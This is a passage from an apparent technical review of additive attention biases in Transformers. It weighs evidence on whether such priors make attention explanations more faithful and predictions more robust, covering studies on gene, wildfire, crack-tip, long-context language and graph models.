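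Deletion areas are harder to compare between two models than between two explanations of the same model. Suppose a second cell classifier relies on gene A alone, with log-odds of −2 + 5A. A ranking that puts A first is perfectly faithful, and its deletion area is 0.22. The correct ranking for the original model is just as faithful but has an area of 0.33, because that model spreads its reliance over three genes. Adding a prior can change how many inputs a model relies on, so a lower deletion area doesn't by itself mean the explanation has become more faithful. Researchers should at least report the area for a random ranking on each model, although the gap between that area and the explanation's area still depends partly on the model.

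Attention maps assign weights to pairs of tokens in each head and layer, so a researcher who wants to rank single tokens has to choose how to combine the weights. A poor choice can make a good map fail a token-removal test. Removing tokens also doesn't test the relations between them. To test whether a prediction depends on the link between two genes, a researcher would break the link and leave both genes in the input.

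### Why agreement with experts proves so little

A bias towards known relations makes those relations show up in the attention map. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 keys are related to the query. When all content scores are equal, those 10 keys get 10% of the weight without the bias and 69% with a bias of 3. A biologist who judged the map by its agreement with the textbook would therefore see a large improvement even if the network had learned nothing.

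Training doesn't remove this problem. Later layers may not use a head's output, so its map may match the textbook perfectly while the prediction depends on something else. The map also doesn't show how much of the agreement came from training, because many combinations of bias and content score give the same weights. The concentration and importance scores in the scTransformer study have this weakness too. Even models without correct knowledge can agree with experts. The networks that Caranzano and colleagues trained with random pathways also ranked known disease genes highly.

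Plausibility can also be built in before attention is computed. *BiScale-GTR* (Yang and Daescu, 2026) uses a Transformer whose tokens are fragments of molecules. Its additive bias combines three learned terms, for whether two fragments are connected, how far apart they are and what type of bond joins them. Yang and Daescu report that the fragments with the highest importance scores are chemically meaningful. But they had already removed fragments that were chemically implausible or that cut through common functional groups, leaving a vocabulary of 677 out of 800. Even a random ranking of the remaining fragments would therefore often highlight ones that a chemist recognises.

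Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* that a model's attention can be a poor guide to what its predictions depend on. They studied a Transformer trained to predict hidden cells in a database, where a row of one table can refer to a row of another, as an order refers to a customer. One of the model's attention operations has a hard mask that lets a row attend only to the rows that refer to it, so all the attention weight in that operation falls on real links, whatever the model has learned. They point out that attention to these links is therefore no evidence of learning.

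They looked instead at how selectively the model attends among the permitted links and whether its predictions depend on those links. They compared four copies of the model with the same architecture and starting parameters, each trained on artificial databases from a different generator. Entropy in the table is scaled so that 1 means equal weight on every permitted link, which makes it 1 minus scTransformer's concentration score. For the last two columns, they tested the copies on 384 hidden cells from a real database, either shuffling the links while leaving every cell value in place or switching off the masked attention operation.

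| Source of training data | Entropy | Weight on the top link | Rise in error, links shuffled | Change in error, attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelDiff | 0.843 | 0.396 | 83.6% | +0.127 |
| GRDM | 0.858 | 0.394 | 5.3% | −0.002 |
| RDB-PFN | 0.890 | 0.361 | 3.4% | +0.003 |
| PluRel | 0.898 | 0.361 | 6.1% | 0.000 |
| None (untrained) | – | – | 4.9% | −0.025 |

The models trained on RelDiff and GRDM data attend almost equally selectively, so comparing their attention maps would not reveal that only the RelDiff model depends on the links. Shuffling the links hurts the GRDM model about as much as it hurts an untrained network.

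The shuffled database is itself an unusual input, so the untrained network is an important control. It shows how much of the rise in error comes from the architecture alone. Dubey and colleagues also shuffled a quarter, half and three quarters of the links. The RelDiff model's error rose steadily as more links were shuffled, so it is less likely that the model was only reacting to one extreme input.

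A further experiment on the RelDiff model shows that an attention operation can be active without affecting the prediction. The model has a second route between tables, through which a cell reads the row that its own row refers to. Blocking this route raised the error from 0.258 to 0.453, and switching off the masked attention as well left the error unchanged to six decimal places. With only the second route blocked, the masked attention still ran and its output was about as large as before, but nothing it computed could reach the prediction. Its attention map would still have looked like that of a working component.

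The RelDiff model probably came to depend on links because they were more useful for prediction in its training data. Adding information from the linked row improved the prediction of a hidden value by 0.072 in R² there, compared with 0.009 or less in the other three training sets. If so, a table of relations that repeats what the inputs already contain may appear in the attention map without ever becoming important to the prediction. This evidence is only observational, since the four training sets differ in many other ways and there is one model for each. The GRDM model had also never trained on text columns, because the available version of its data had converted them to numbers.

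A model can also depend on a relation that doesn't help it. On a database of beer ratings, shuffling the links improved the RelDiff model's predictions of which users would leave, raising the AUC from 0.612 to 0.673. A faithful explanation of the original predictions would have to include links that made them worse.

These experiments use a hard mask. A finite bias does not guarantee complete agreement with the table, but it still increases agreement.

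### Wind and slope in wildfire forecasts

*Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* (Esparza, Ayanzadeh et al., 2026) examines an actual additive bias, and looks at what the bias contains separately from how the forecast behaves. Its models take a 64 by 64 kilometre map of today's fires, weather, terrain, vegetation and population, and predict which square kilometres will be burning tomorrow. The dataset contains 18,545 such maps from the United States.

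Fire tends to spread with the wind and uphill, so the attention score contains a term for each:

q_i·k_j/√d + R_ij + λW_ij + γS_ij

R_ij is a learned bias for relative position. For the wind term, let Δx and Δy be the number of columns and rows from token i to token j, and θ the bearing of the wind. Then

W_ij = Δx sin θ − Δy cos θ

The slope term has the same form, with the average gradient of the terrain in place of the wind:

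S_ij = Δx g_x + Δy g_y

It is positive if j lies uphill of i. Each layer learns its own λ and γ, which start at zero and can become negative.

Each term is the difference between a number for the key's position and one for the query's. The query's number cancels in the softmax, as Esparza and colleagues note. All tokens in an attention window therefore get the same bias towards one side of it. In a window four columns wide, with a bearing of due east, λ = 0.5 and equal content scores, the weight rises from 10% on the westernmost column to 46% on the easternmost. This holds even for a token already at the eastern edge, so the bias expresses a preference for one side of the window rather than a relation between particular places.

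It is also unclear whether the bias favours upwind or downwind places. The paper describes W as positive when j lies downwind of i, so a positive λ would make each place attend more to places downwind, although any fire that reaches it is more likely to come from upwind. But wind bearings in weather data normally give the direction the wind comes from. If the data follow that convention, W is positive when j lies upwind of i, which makes more physical sense but contradicts the paper's description.

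To test whether the bias helps, Esparza and colleagues added three changes, one at a time, to each of five networks. The first is a gate that reduces the influence of weather and terrain far from the current fire. The second is an attention stage with λ and γ frozen at zero, and the third makes them trainable. SwinUNETR already had attention, so the second change doesn't alter it. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three training runs.

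| Network | Original | With gate | Attention, biases frozen at zero | Attention, biases learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinUNETR | 0.334 | 0.358 | 0.359 | 0.364 |
| MK-UNet | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.338 | 0.352 |
| CAFIM-CNN | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.351 | 0.346 |
| U-Net | 0.346 | 0.352 | 0.344 | 0.346 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.327 | 0.335 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The frozen control has the same attention stage and starts from the same function, so comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the biases. They helped MK-UNet most, but much of that gain only offset the harm from adding attention. They made little or no difference to U-Net and the autoencoder, and CAFIM-CNN did slightly worse with them.

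The gain for SwinUNETR is doubtful. In a second experiment, Esparza and colleagues trained SwinUNETR with the same wind and slope biases, then replaced one or both variables with others, such as population density or a vegetation index. The wind and slope version scored 0.3594 this time, no better than the frozen control in the first experiment. Replacing both variables with population density gave 0.3602, and replacing slope with vegetation gave 0.3614. None of the seven replacements differed significantly from wind and slope. They take this as a sign that the mechanism is robust to the choice of variable. It also means the physical content of the bias made no measurable difference to accuracy.

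The forecast depends mostly on where the fire is today. Randomly exchanging today's fire maps between examples lowered the F1 score by 0.25, about ten times as much as exchanging any other input. Wind can therefore have little effect on the forecast, at least on this dataset.

Esparza and colleagues then checked where the learned bias points. They reduced it to a single direction for each map and counted how often that direction was within 45° of each of three other directions. A random direction would be that close 25% of the time.

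| Compared with | Share of maps within 45°, across the five networks |
|---|---|
| Wind direction in the input | 98.3–98.6% |
| Average uphill direction | 20.8–48.0% |
| Observed movement of the fire by the next day | 28.6–29.0% |

The near-perfect match with the wind is largely circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because they built the bias from the same wind data. The match confirms that training did not reverse or scramble the bias, but it could not reveal a mistake about what the bearing means, since both sides of the comparison use the same bearing. The match is lower for the slope bias mainly because terrain varies within a map while wind hardly does, so the average slope in a window often differs from the average over the whole map.

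The bias matches the fire's movement only weakly, but a model can still rely heavily on a bias that predicts poorly. The weak match therefore doesn't show whether the forecast is faithful to the bias. Testing that would require changing the wind, or setting λ to zero, in a trained model and measuring how the forecast changes. Esparza and colleagues recommend tests of this kind for future work.

They did run such a test on another part of the system, which looks up past fires in similar conditions and uses what happened next to correct the forecast. An analyst can inspect the three past fires behind each correction. With SwinUNETR, the correction raised the score from 0.3640 to 0.3673. Reversing the wind in the search, so that it retrieved fires from the wrong conditions, brought the score back to 0.3638. But correction networks trained with randomly chosen fires scored 0.3662, and ones trained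 with the same average fire map every time scored 0.3658. All these differences are small, and similarity evidently contributed little or nothing to accuracy. The three past fires therefore look like a convincing reason for the correction, even though a network trained with random fires would have corrected the forecast about as well.

### Training a model towards a faithful explanation

Models guided by a training loss or a special architecture provide better evidence that domain knowledge can make explanations more faithful. They don't use an additive bias, so their results don't directly apply to models that do.

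Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, guide image classifiers with outlines of the object in each training image. What they call attention is a Grad-CAM map, which uses gradients to estimate how much each region contributes to the score of the correct class. It is not a map of attention weights, and it works for networks that have none. Their loss adds

β − α

to the usual training objective, where α is the average value of the map inside the outline and β the average outside it. Training therefore rewards the network for a map that covers the whole object and nothing else.

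They tested six networks on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, with ten data splits for each combination. The maps matched the outlines much better, as expected from the loss. For a Vision Transformer on the pet images, the overlap rose from 7.9% to 79.9%. More importantly, the maps also did better on tests that the loss does not directly target. The area under the deletion curve was 13.6% lower than for unguided networks, and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher.

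The paper's headline figures are larger, at 39% and 35.3%, because they compare CAMAL with networks guided by rough object regions from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. Together, the two comparisons imply that CLIP's guidance made the explanations less faithful than no guidance, with a deletion area roughly 40% higher and an insertion area about 20% lower than for the unguided networks. Hundal and colleagues found that CLIP's regions were often fragmented or in the wrong place, so guidance seems to help only if the knowledge behind it is good.

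CAMAL was more accurate than the unguided networks in 16 of the 18 combinations, by as much as 12 percentage points. A more accurate network may simply be more confident when the object is visible, which could account for part of the insertion result. This is less of a concern in the comparison with CLIP guidance, where each method was more accurate about half the time.

It is also unclear whether guidance changed what the networks relied on or only improved their maps. An unguided network may depend on the whole animal while its Grad-CAM map highlights just an ear. Testing both networks on images with the outlined object deleted, regardless of what their maps highlight, would help distinguish these possibilities.

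The crack-tip study adds a control that CAMAL lacks, which is guidance that is deliberately wrong. Talies and colleagues train a convolutional network to find the tip of a crack in a sheet of aluminium from measurements of how the surface moves under load. Fracture mechanics predicts a region of high stress around the tip, and the researchers used this stress field as the target for the network's explanation, a variant of Grad-CAM. The loss is

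prediction loss + λ(1 − cosine similarity between explanation and target)

with λ = 2. The first 30 rounds of training used the prediction loss alone, because guidance needs a meaningful explanation to work on. The researchers trained ten networks for each of four targets and ten without guidance. Two targets came from the stress field, and two directed the explanation to corners of the image. The deletion score is the area under the curve, so lower is better.

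| Target for the explanation | Deletion score before guidance | Deletion score after | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, high or low | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Square in one corner | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Two corners, fading | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| No guidance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Explanations became more faithful with the physical targets and less faithful with the misleading single-corner target. With the misleading target of two fading corners, the change was well within the variation between runs. Longer training can't explain the improvement, because the networks with misleading targets trained for as long. The two sets of figures for the unguided networks are less useful as a control, because their averages, spreads and confidence intervals match exactly, which suggests that a single measurement was listed twice.

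The misleading targets also illustrate the circularity problem. Talies and colleagues could move a network's explanation towards a corner while the network still located cracks at least as well as an unguided one. Judging by the deletion scores, these networks depended on the corners less than their explanations implied. Training can therefore make an explanation look right without making it true. If the target had been plausible instead of absurd, only a test like deletion would have revealed the mismatch.

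Physical guidance improved both faithfulness and prediction in this study, but networks that did better on one did not always do better on the other. The networks with the graded stress target had the best deletion score but the worst result on unfamiliar data. On a much larger specimen with different loading, they produced a single clear crack tip in only 67% of images, compared with 86% for the unguided networks and 94% for those with the simpler stress target.

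Guidance has also made actual attention weights more faithful. Vargas and colleagues trained a Transformer to find passages in clinical trial reports that answer a medical question. Their loss is KL(r‖a), where r puts weight on the words that experts marked as evidence and a is the model's attention to each word. They tested faithfulness with sufficiency, which measures how much of the original output is lost when the model sees only the words its explanation ranks highest. Lower is better, and with stronger guidance it fell from 0.2073 to 0.0939.

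The loss in that study is weaker than it looks because the formula, as written, applies a second softmax to the attention weights before comparing them with the experts' evidence. These weights already lie between 0 and 1, so the second softmax makes them nearly equal. In a passage of 128 tokens, even a token with all the attention would end up with only 2.1%. The loss can still push attention in the right direction, but it can never reach its target if the experts marked just a few words.

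Rigotti and colleagues rely on architecture as well as a loss. Their Concept Transformer attends to a list of concepts that the user defines, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A loss trains the attention weights to match known relations between images, concepts and classes, which makes the explanations plausible by construction. For faithfulness, the model computes the score of each class as a plain sum over concepts:

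score of class c = Σ_k a_k v_kc

where a_k is the attention weight on concept k, and v_kc is what that concept contributes to class c per unit of weight. No later layer can ignore or reinterpret the result, so the contribution of each concept is exactly a_k v_kc.

Even here, the attention weight alone is not the explanation, because a concept's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its value. A concept with a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.07, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2 contributes 0.6. The guarantee also covers only the last step, in which the concepts determine the class. It doesn't cover why the model gave a concept its weight, which could still depend on an irrelevant feature of the image. An ordinary Transformer with an additive bias lacks this guarantee, because its many later layers can transform or discard what each head produces.

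### The comparison that is missing

The most direct evidence would come from training the same Transformer with and without an additive bias, choosing versions with equal accuracy, and running a deletion test on both. Equal accuracy matters because a prior that improves predictions can also change the model's confidence, and therefore the deletion curve. None of the studies discussed so far, of Graphormer, the Particle Transformer, scTransformer, ERNIE-RNA or the wildfire models, makes this comparison.

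The closest result comes from Wang, Gandrakota and colleagues, who limited each head of the Particle Transformer to its highest-scoring particles, in effect running an insertion test of the attention map. They tested only the model with the physics bias, so we can't tell from this result whether the bias made the map more or less faithful.

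## Do the biases make predictions more robust?

The clearest evidence that an additive bias can make a model more robust comes from language models working on texts longer than any in their training data. This doesn't show that a bias also helps when observations are scarce, the data come from a new source, someone tampers with the input, or the prior is wrong.

### Longer inputs

Language models used to fail on texts only slightly longer than those they were trained on. *Train Short, Test Long* traced the failure to how the models represented word order and proposed using ALiBi's distance penalty instead. The table shows the perplexity (lower is better) of four versions of a model trained on 1,024 tokens at a time.

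| Text length | Sine and cosine patterns | Rotary encoding | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 19.34 | 19.33 | 18.80 | 18.66 |
| 2,024 | 51.09 | 31.17 | 18.34 | 18.05 |
| 4,024 | 144.00 | 44.30 | 19.44 | 17.95 |
| 16,024 | 453.32 | 106.99 | out of memory | 17.98 |

ALiBi does slightly better on texts longer than its training length, but probably not because it uses the extra words. The researchers had cut the test text into chunks, and the first words of each chunk have almost no context to predict them from. Longer chunks mean fewer such words. When the researchers instead moved the window one token at a time, so that every prediction had the full context, a model trained on sequences of 512 tokens did slightly worse with 3,072 tokens of context (18.30) than with 512 (17.98).

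The penalty keeps attention on recent tokens, so each prediction depends on much the same words however long the text is. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) gives this explanation for an ALiBi model whose perplexity was 23.87 at 512 tokens and 22.84 at 65,536. The original designers also tried learning the penalty's steepness during training, but those models did not cope well with long texts, probably because short training texts contain no information about long distances.

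Keeping attention on recent tokens makes distant facts hard to retrieve. Perplexity can hide this loss, because a language model can reach a low perplexity by attending only to nearby words, as *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) points out. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) therefore distinguishes weak extrapolation, where perplexity holds steady on long texts, from strong extrapolation, where the model can also do tasks that need the whole text. GOAT's results on long texts are perplexities too, so they show only weak extrapolation.

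*When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval in three published ALiBi models, all trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each model had to repeat a password from up to 4,096 tokens earlier in the text. The scores are areas under the accuracy curve, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Password before filler text, within training length | Beyond it | Password inside a document, within training length | Beyond it |
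|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Falcon-RW | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| MPT | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

Perplexity also rose sharply in these models, starting at about 1.5 times the training length. Schröder and colleagues could not tell whether the penalty or the unfamiliar length caused the rise.

Schröder and colleagues suspected a rounding problem. In the 16-bit number format that many models use, e raised to a power of about −90 rounds to zero. In BLOOM's steepest head, the penalty alone reaches this limit about 124 tokens back. For a query at position 2,048 and content scores of zero, the penalty sets 36% of the attention weights to exactly zero, averaged over heads, and so acts as an unintended hard mask. But preventing the rounding made no difference in smaller models that they trained themselves, presumably because a weight just above the limit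 is as useless as a weight of zero.

A gentler penalty, which grows with the logarithm of the distance D rather than D itself, did help. It multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by (D + 1)^(−m), where m is the slope. With a slope of 1/2, a token 1,000 places back keeps about 3% of its weight, compared with a fraction e^(−500) under ALiBi. Combined with new slopes and a cap on the content scores, this change raised the score on inputs longer than those in training from 0.05 to 0.98 when the password came before filler text, and from 0.13 to 0.58 when it was inside a document.

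Bianchessi and colleagues let each head learn the shape of the penalty:

b = −|D/α|^β

A β of 1 gives ALiBi, and a smaller β makes the penalty grow more slowly with distance. The method retrieved information accurately at 500 times the training length. In the model with the longest reach, some heads had a negative β, which suppresses nearby tokens and leaves distant ones almost unpenalised. Such heads would be harmful on their own, because predicting the next word also requires the nearby ones.

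A steep distance penalty is therefore a good safeguard only if distant items don't matter. In the outbreak example, a model is right to ignore a sick person ten miles away, but in RNA, two bases far apart in the chain can pair. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *BEACON* that ALiBi was more effective than older position encodings on RNA tasks. Their finding is about accuracy and doesn't show that the model can handle RNAs longer than those in training.

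### Scarce observations

The strongest claim for a physics-based bias is for the Physics-Guided Transformer, which derives its bias from the heat kernel. Zeraatkar and colleagues tested how well it reconstructs the temperature along a rod from a few scattered measurements. The table shows the relative reconstruction error.

| Measurements | Physics-Guided Transformer | Physics-informed network | Sine network |
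|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0059 | 0.226 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.0028 | 0.332 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.0026 | 0.313 | 0.34 |

With 100 measurements, the Physics-Guided Transformer's error is 38 times lower than that of the physics-informed network, a small network trained with a penalty for violating the heat equation. But the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from the bias, because neither the physics-informed network nor the sine network is a Transformer, and both are much smaller. The paper lists 405 million parameters for the Physics-Guided Transformer, 66,500 for the physics-informed network and 26,419 for the sine network.

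The model's training loss also includes the heat equation, the initial temperature and the conditions at the ends of the rod. Together these determine the temperature everywhere, so in principle a model could solve this problem without any measurements.

Zeraatkar and colleagues compared the same model with and without the bias only in their second test, on flow past a cylinder with 1,500 measurements. In that test, they switched the bias and the equation penalty on and off separately.

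| Attention bias | Equation penalty in the loss | Reconstruction error | Violation of the flow equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.000065 | 0.00083 |
| No | Yes | 0.00030 | 0.013 |
| Yes | No | 0.000088 | 0.0029 |
| No | No | 0.00036 | 0.035 |

The bias cuts the error to about a quarter, with or without the penalty. This is the right comparison, but it may use the wrong error. The paper's main results list the same 0.000065 as the full model's training error, while the model's relative error on a complete snapshot of the flow is 0.034. The table therefore probably shows how closely each version fits the measurements it received, whereas a robust reconstruction must also be accurate between them.

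The bias also reduces how much the predicted flow violates the equations, by a factor of 12 to 16. However, a flow can obey the equations and still be the wrong flow. The sine network violated the equations least of all the methods in the main comparison (0.00039), but its relative error was 0.69. Zeraatkar and colleagues ran the comparison only with 1,500 measurements, so we don't know whether the bias matters more when there are fewer.

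They also added noise to the measurements, up to 20% of the signal's standard deviation. The average velocity error stayed between 0.041 and 0.063 with no clear trend. They credit the bias for this stability, but they didn't run this test on a model without it. A second version, with the same bias but a different data loss, was far less stable. Its error rose from 0.041 on clean data to 0.155 at 10% noise, then fell to 0.040 at 20%. The bias evidently doesn't guarantee stability, and such jumps suggest that chance differences between training runs may matter as much as the noise.

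A bias may also help when training data are scarce. On a Wikipedia corpus of 103 million tokens, with 3,072 tokens at a time, a model with ALiBi had a perplexity of 17.60, compared with 18.67 for one with sine and cosine patterns. In a model about five times as large, trained on 461 gigabytes of text, the two methods were practically equal (8.84 and 8.83). *Train Short, Test Long* suggests that the preference for recent words helps most when data are limited, although the model size also changed. The gain from scTransformer's mask with 1% of the training data is consistent with this but was within the variation between runs.

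### New conditions

A prior could help a model under new conditions if the relations it encodes still hold there. For example, the formula for the mass of a pair of particles is the same in every collider. Conditional probabilities from hospital records can differ between hospitals, because another hospital may order different tests for the same diagnosis. The source of the prior may therefore matter more for this kind of robustness than its inclusion in the attention score.

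Learning from many physical systems has so far not been a substitute for such relations. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five families of large networks that forecast how physical systems evolve, using eight equations. They varied how much the system changes between frames and how complex its starting state is. They also trained every model on three mixtures of data. The table compares the mixture weighted towards simple cases with the one weighted towards complex cases. Relative error is a model's error divided by its own error under familiar conditions, averaged over models and equations.

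| Test conditions | Error, simple mixture | Error, complex mixture | Relative error, simple mixture | Relative error, complex mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar starting state | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Unfamiliar rate of change | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |

An unfamiliar rate of change increases error the most. The median increase, for models trained on a balanced mixture, is 1.9-fold, but a few hard cases raise the average, particularly waves, where the error grows about ninefold. Pretraining on other physical systems made predictions worse in 37.5% of the combinations of model family and equation. Larger pretrained models also lost more accuracy than smaller ones, relative to their performance under familiar conditions.

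The two ways of measuring robustness give opposite results for the training mixture. The complex mixture lowers the error under all three conditions, but most under familiar ones, so the relative error rises. An attention bias that mainly improves predictions on familiar data could also lower the error while raising the relative error, so researchers need to report both.

The five families differ in many ways, and Chu and colleagues did not add or remove an attention bias in any of them. Comparisons that isolate the bias, such as those for Graphormer and the Particle Transformer, use test data from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the bias helps on data from other sources. The X-ray landmark study doesn't show this either, because its prior entered through image channels instead of attention.

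In theory, a bias computed from a formula has an advantage over the learned content scores because the formula specifies how the bias should change. The heat kernel, for example, contains the time between two measurements, so if that time doubles, the bias widens by the correct amount without retraining. Zeraatkar and colleagues reconstructed each field from measurements of that same field, so their results don't show whether this advantage carries over to new conditions.

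### Attacks on the graph behind the bias

If a model computes its bias from the input, anyone who can change the input can also change the bias. Graphormer's path lengths are especially vulnerable because one link can lie on the shortest path between many pairs. Suppose 20 people form a chain, each linked to the next. Removing the middle link leaves 100 of the 190 pairs with no path between them, and Graphormer then gives all 100 the learned number for disconnected pairs, in every layer. Linking the two ends of the intact chain would shorten the path for 45 pairs.

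*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) designed attacks on Graphormer and four other Transformers for graphs. An attacker with full access to a model normally calculates how the error changes with each link, then alters the links that would increase it most. This doesn't work directly on Graphormer, because the path lengths it uses are whole numbers and don't change smoothly.

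Foth and colleagues therefore let each link exist with a probability p and count it as 1/p steps long. A link with a probability of 0.1 counts as ten steps, so it shortens few paths. If a path length falls between two whole numbers, they interpolate between the biases learned for those numbers. The attack adjusts the probabilities over 125 iterations, draws 20 ordinary graphs from them and keeps the one that harms the model's predictions most.

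The results varied by task:

- **Fake news.** The models judge a news story from the tree of users who shared it, and the attacker adds users from other trees. Changing 2% of the links can halve a model's accuracy. Graphormer was among the least robust models, and a simple graph network without attention held up better than some of the Transformers. Another Transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust.
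- **Finding clusters in artificial graphs.** Under small attacks, the Transformers were consistently more accurate than the simpler networks, though they were also more accurate before the attack.
- **Online discussions.** All the models lost accuracy at a similar rate.

These comparisons are between complete models. Foth and colleagues did not attack a Graphormer without its distance bias, so Graphormer's weakness on fake news may have other causes. For instance, Graphormer also receives each item's number of links as an input feature, which the attack changes too.

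Training on attacked graphs made Graphormer much more robust on both fake-news datasets, and far more robust than a simple graph network trained the same way. Foth and colleagues credit the flexibility of attention, which can learn to give suspicious links less weight. Robustness to attack thus depends heavily on training, not only on the form of the bias.

How much this matters depends on where the table comes from. Foth and colleagues left out molecules because attacks on them have little practical relevance. A gene catalogue is the same for every patient, so nobody can change it by altering one patient's sample. The risk is greatest for social networks and other graphs that outsiders can edit.

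### A wrong or incomplete prior

Errors in the table can do harm even without an attacker. By the odds formula, the harm depends on how strong the bias is relative to the gap in content scores. Suppose one key out of ten is relevant and has a content score 2 points above the other nine. Without a bias, it receives 45% of the attention weight. If the table wrongly favours one of the other keys, a bias of 1 lowers the relevant key's weight to 41%, a bias of 3 to 21% and a bias of 5 to 5%. A hard mask that excludes the relevant key lowers its weight to zero, whatever its content score. The information can then reach the query only through other tokens, as it did through the placeholder for the visit in the hospital model.

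A finite bias is safer mainly when the error is present during training, like a wrong link in a gene catalogue, because training can adjust the content scores to offset it. Training can't do this for an error that first appears at prediction time.

Two results fit this distinction. Pathformer performed almost as well when trained with a random table of pathway interactions, while the Particle Transformer's accuracy collapsed when Legge and colleagues deleted its bias after training. These results illustrate the distinction but don't prove it, because they involve different models and different kinds of error.

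A stricter test would make a growing share of the table wrong and measure how quickly predictions get worse. Dubey and colleagues did this at prediction time for a hard mask. As they shuffled more of the mask's links, error rose steadily in the model that depended on them. Foth and colleagues ran a similar test for a finite bias when they used random edits as a baseline. On the online discussions, random changes did far less damage than targeted ones, even when the researchers tried many and kept the most damaging. On the artificial clusters, random changes were effective at making predictions worse, because only one item per cluster carries a label and cutting its links removes essential information. In both tasks, however, the graph is the data to be classified, not background knowledge, so changing it may also change the right answer.

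A test of robustness to a noisy graph applies only to the parts of the model that were active. *On Preserving Geometrical Invariance for Superpixel Image Classification using Graph Transformer* (2026) reports that its model loses accuracy more gradually than simpler graph networks as random links are added or removed. But the researchers switched off the model's position and structure encodings for this experiment. The result shows that attention between all parts of an image can compensate for a damaged graph. The experiment didn't test what happens when the encodings are also computed from the damaged graph.

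"Train Short, Test Long", which introduced ALiBi, tested a different kind of error, in the strength of the prior, by drawing the slopes of the distance penalty at random. Some of the models worked well, but the results varied a great deal. A prior of the right general form can evidently tolerate some error in its scale.

Another option is to set the table's weight separately for each input. A learned bias scale λ is fixed once training ends, so it can't shrink when a particular graph is unreliable. *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) uses a gate that weighs information from the graph against information from the items themselves. The paper tests the gate by randomly adding and removing links in two datasets, one where linked items usually belong to the same class and one where they often don't. It reports that when many links were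 changed, the gate gave more weight to the items and kept predictions more consistent. The model has no additive bias, but a λ computed from the input could work similarly.
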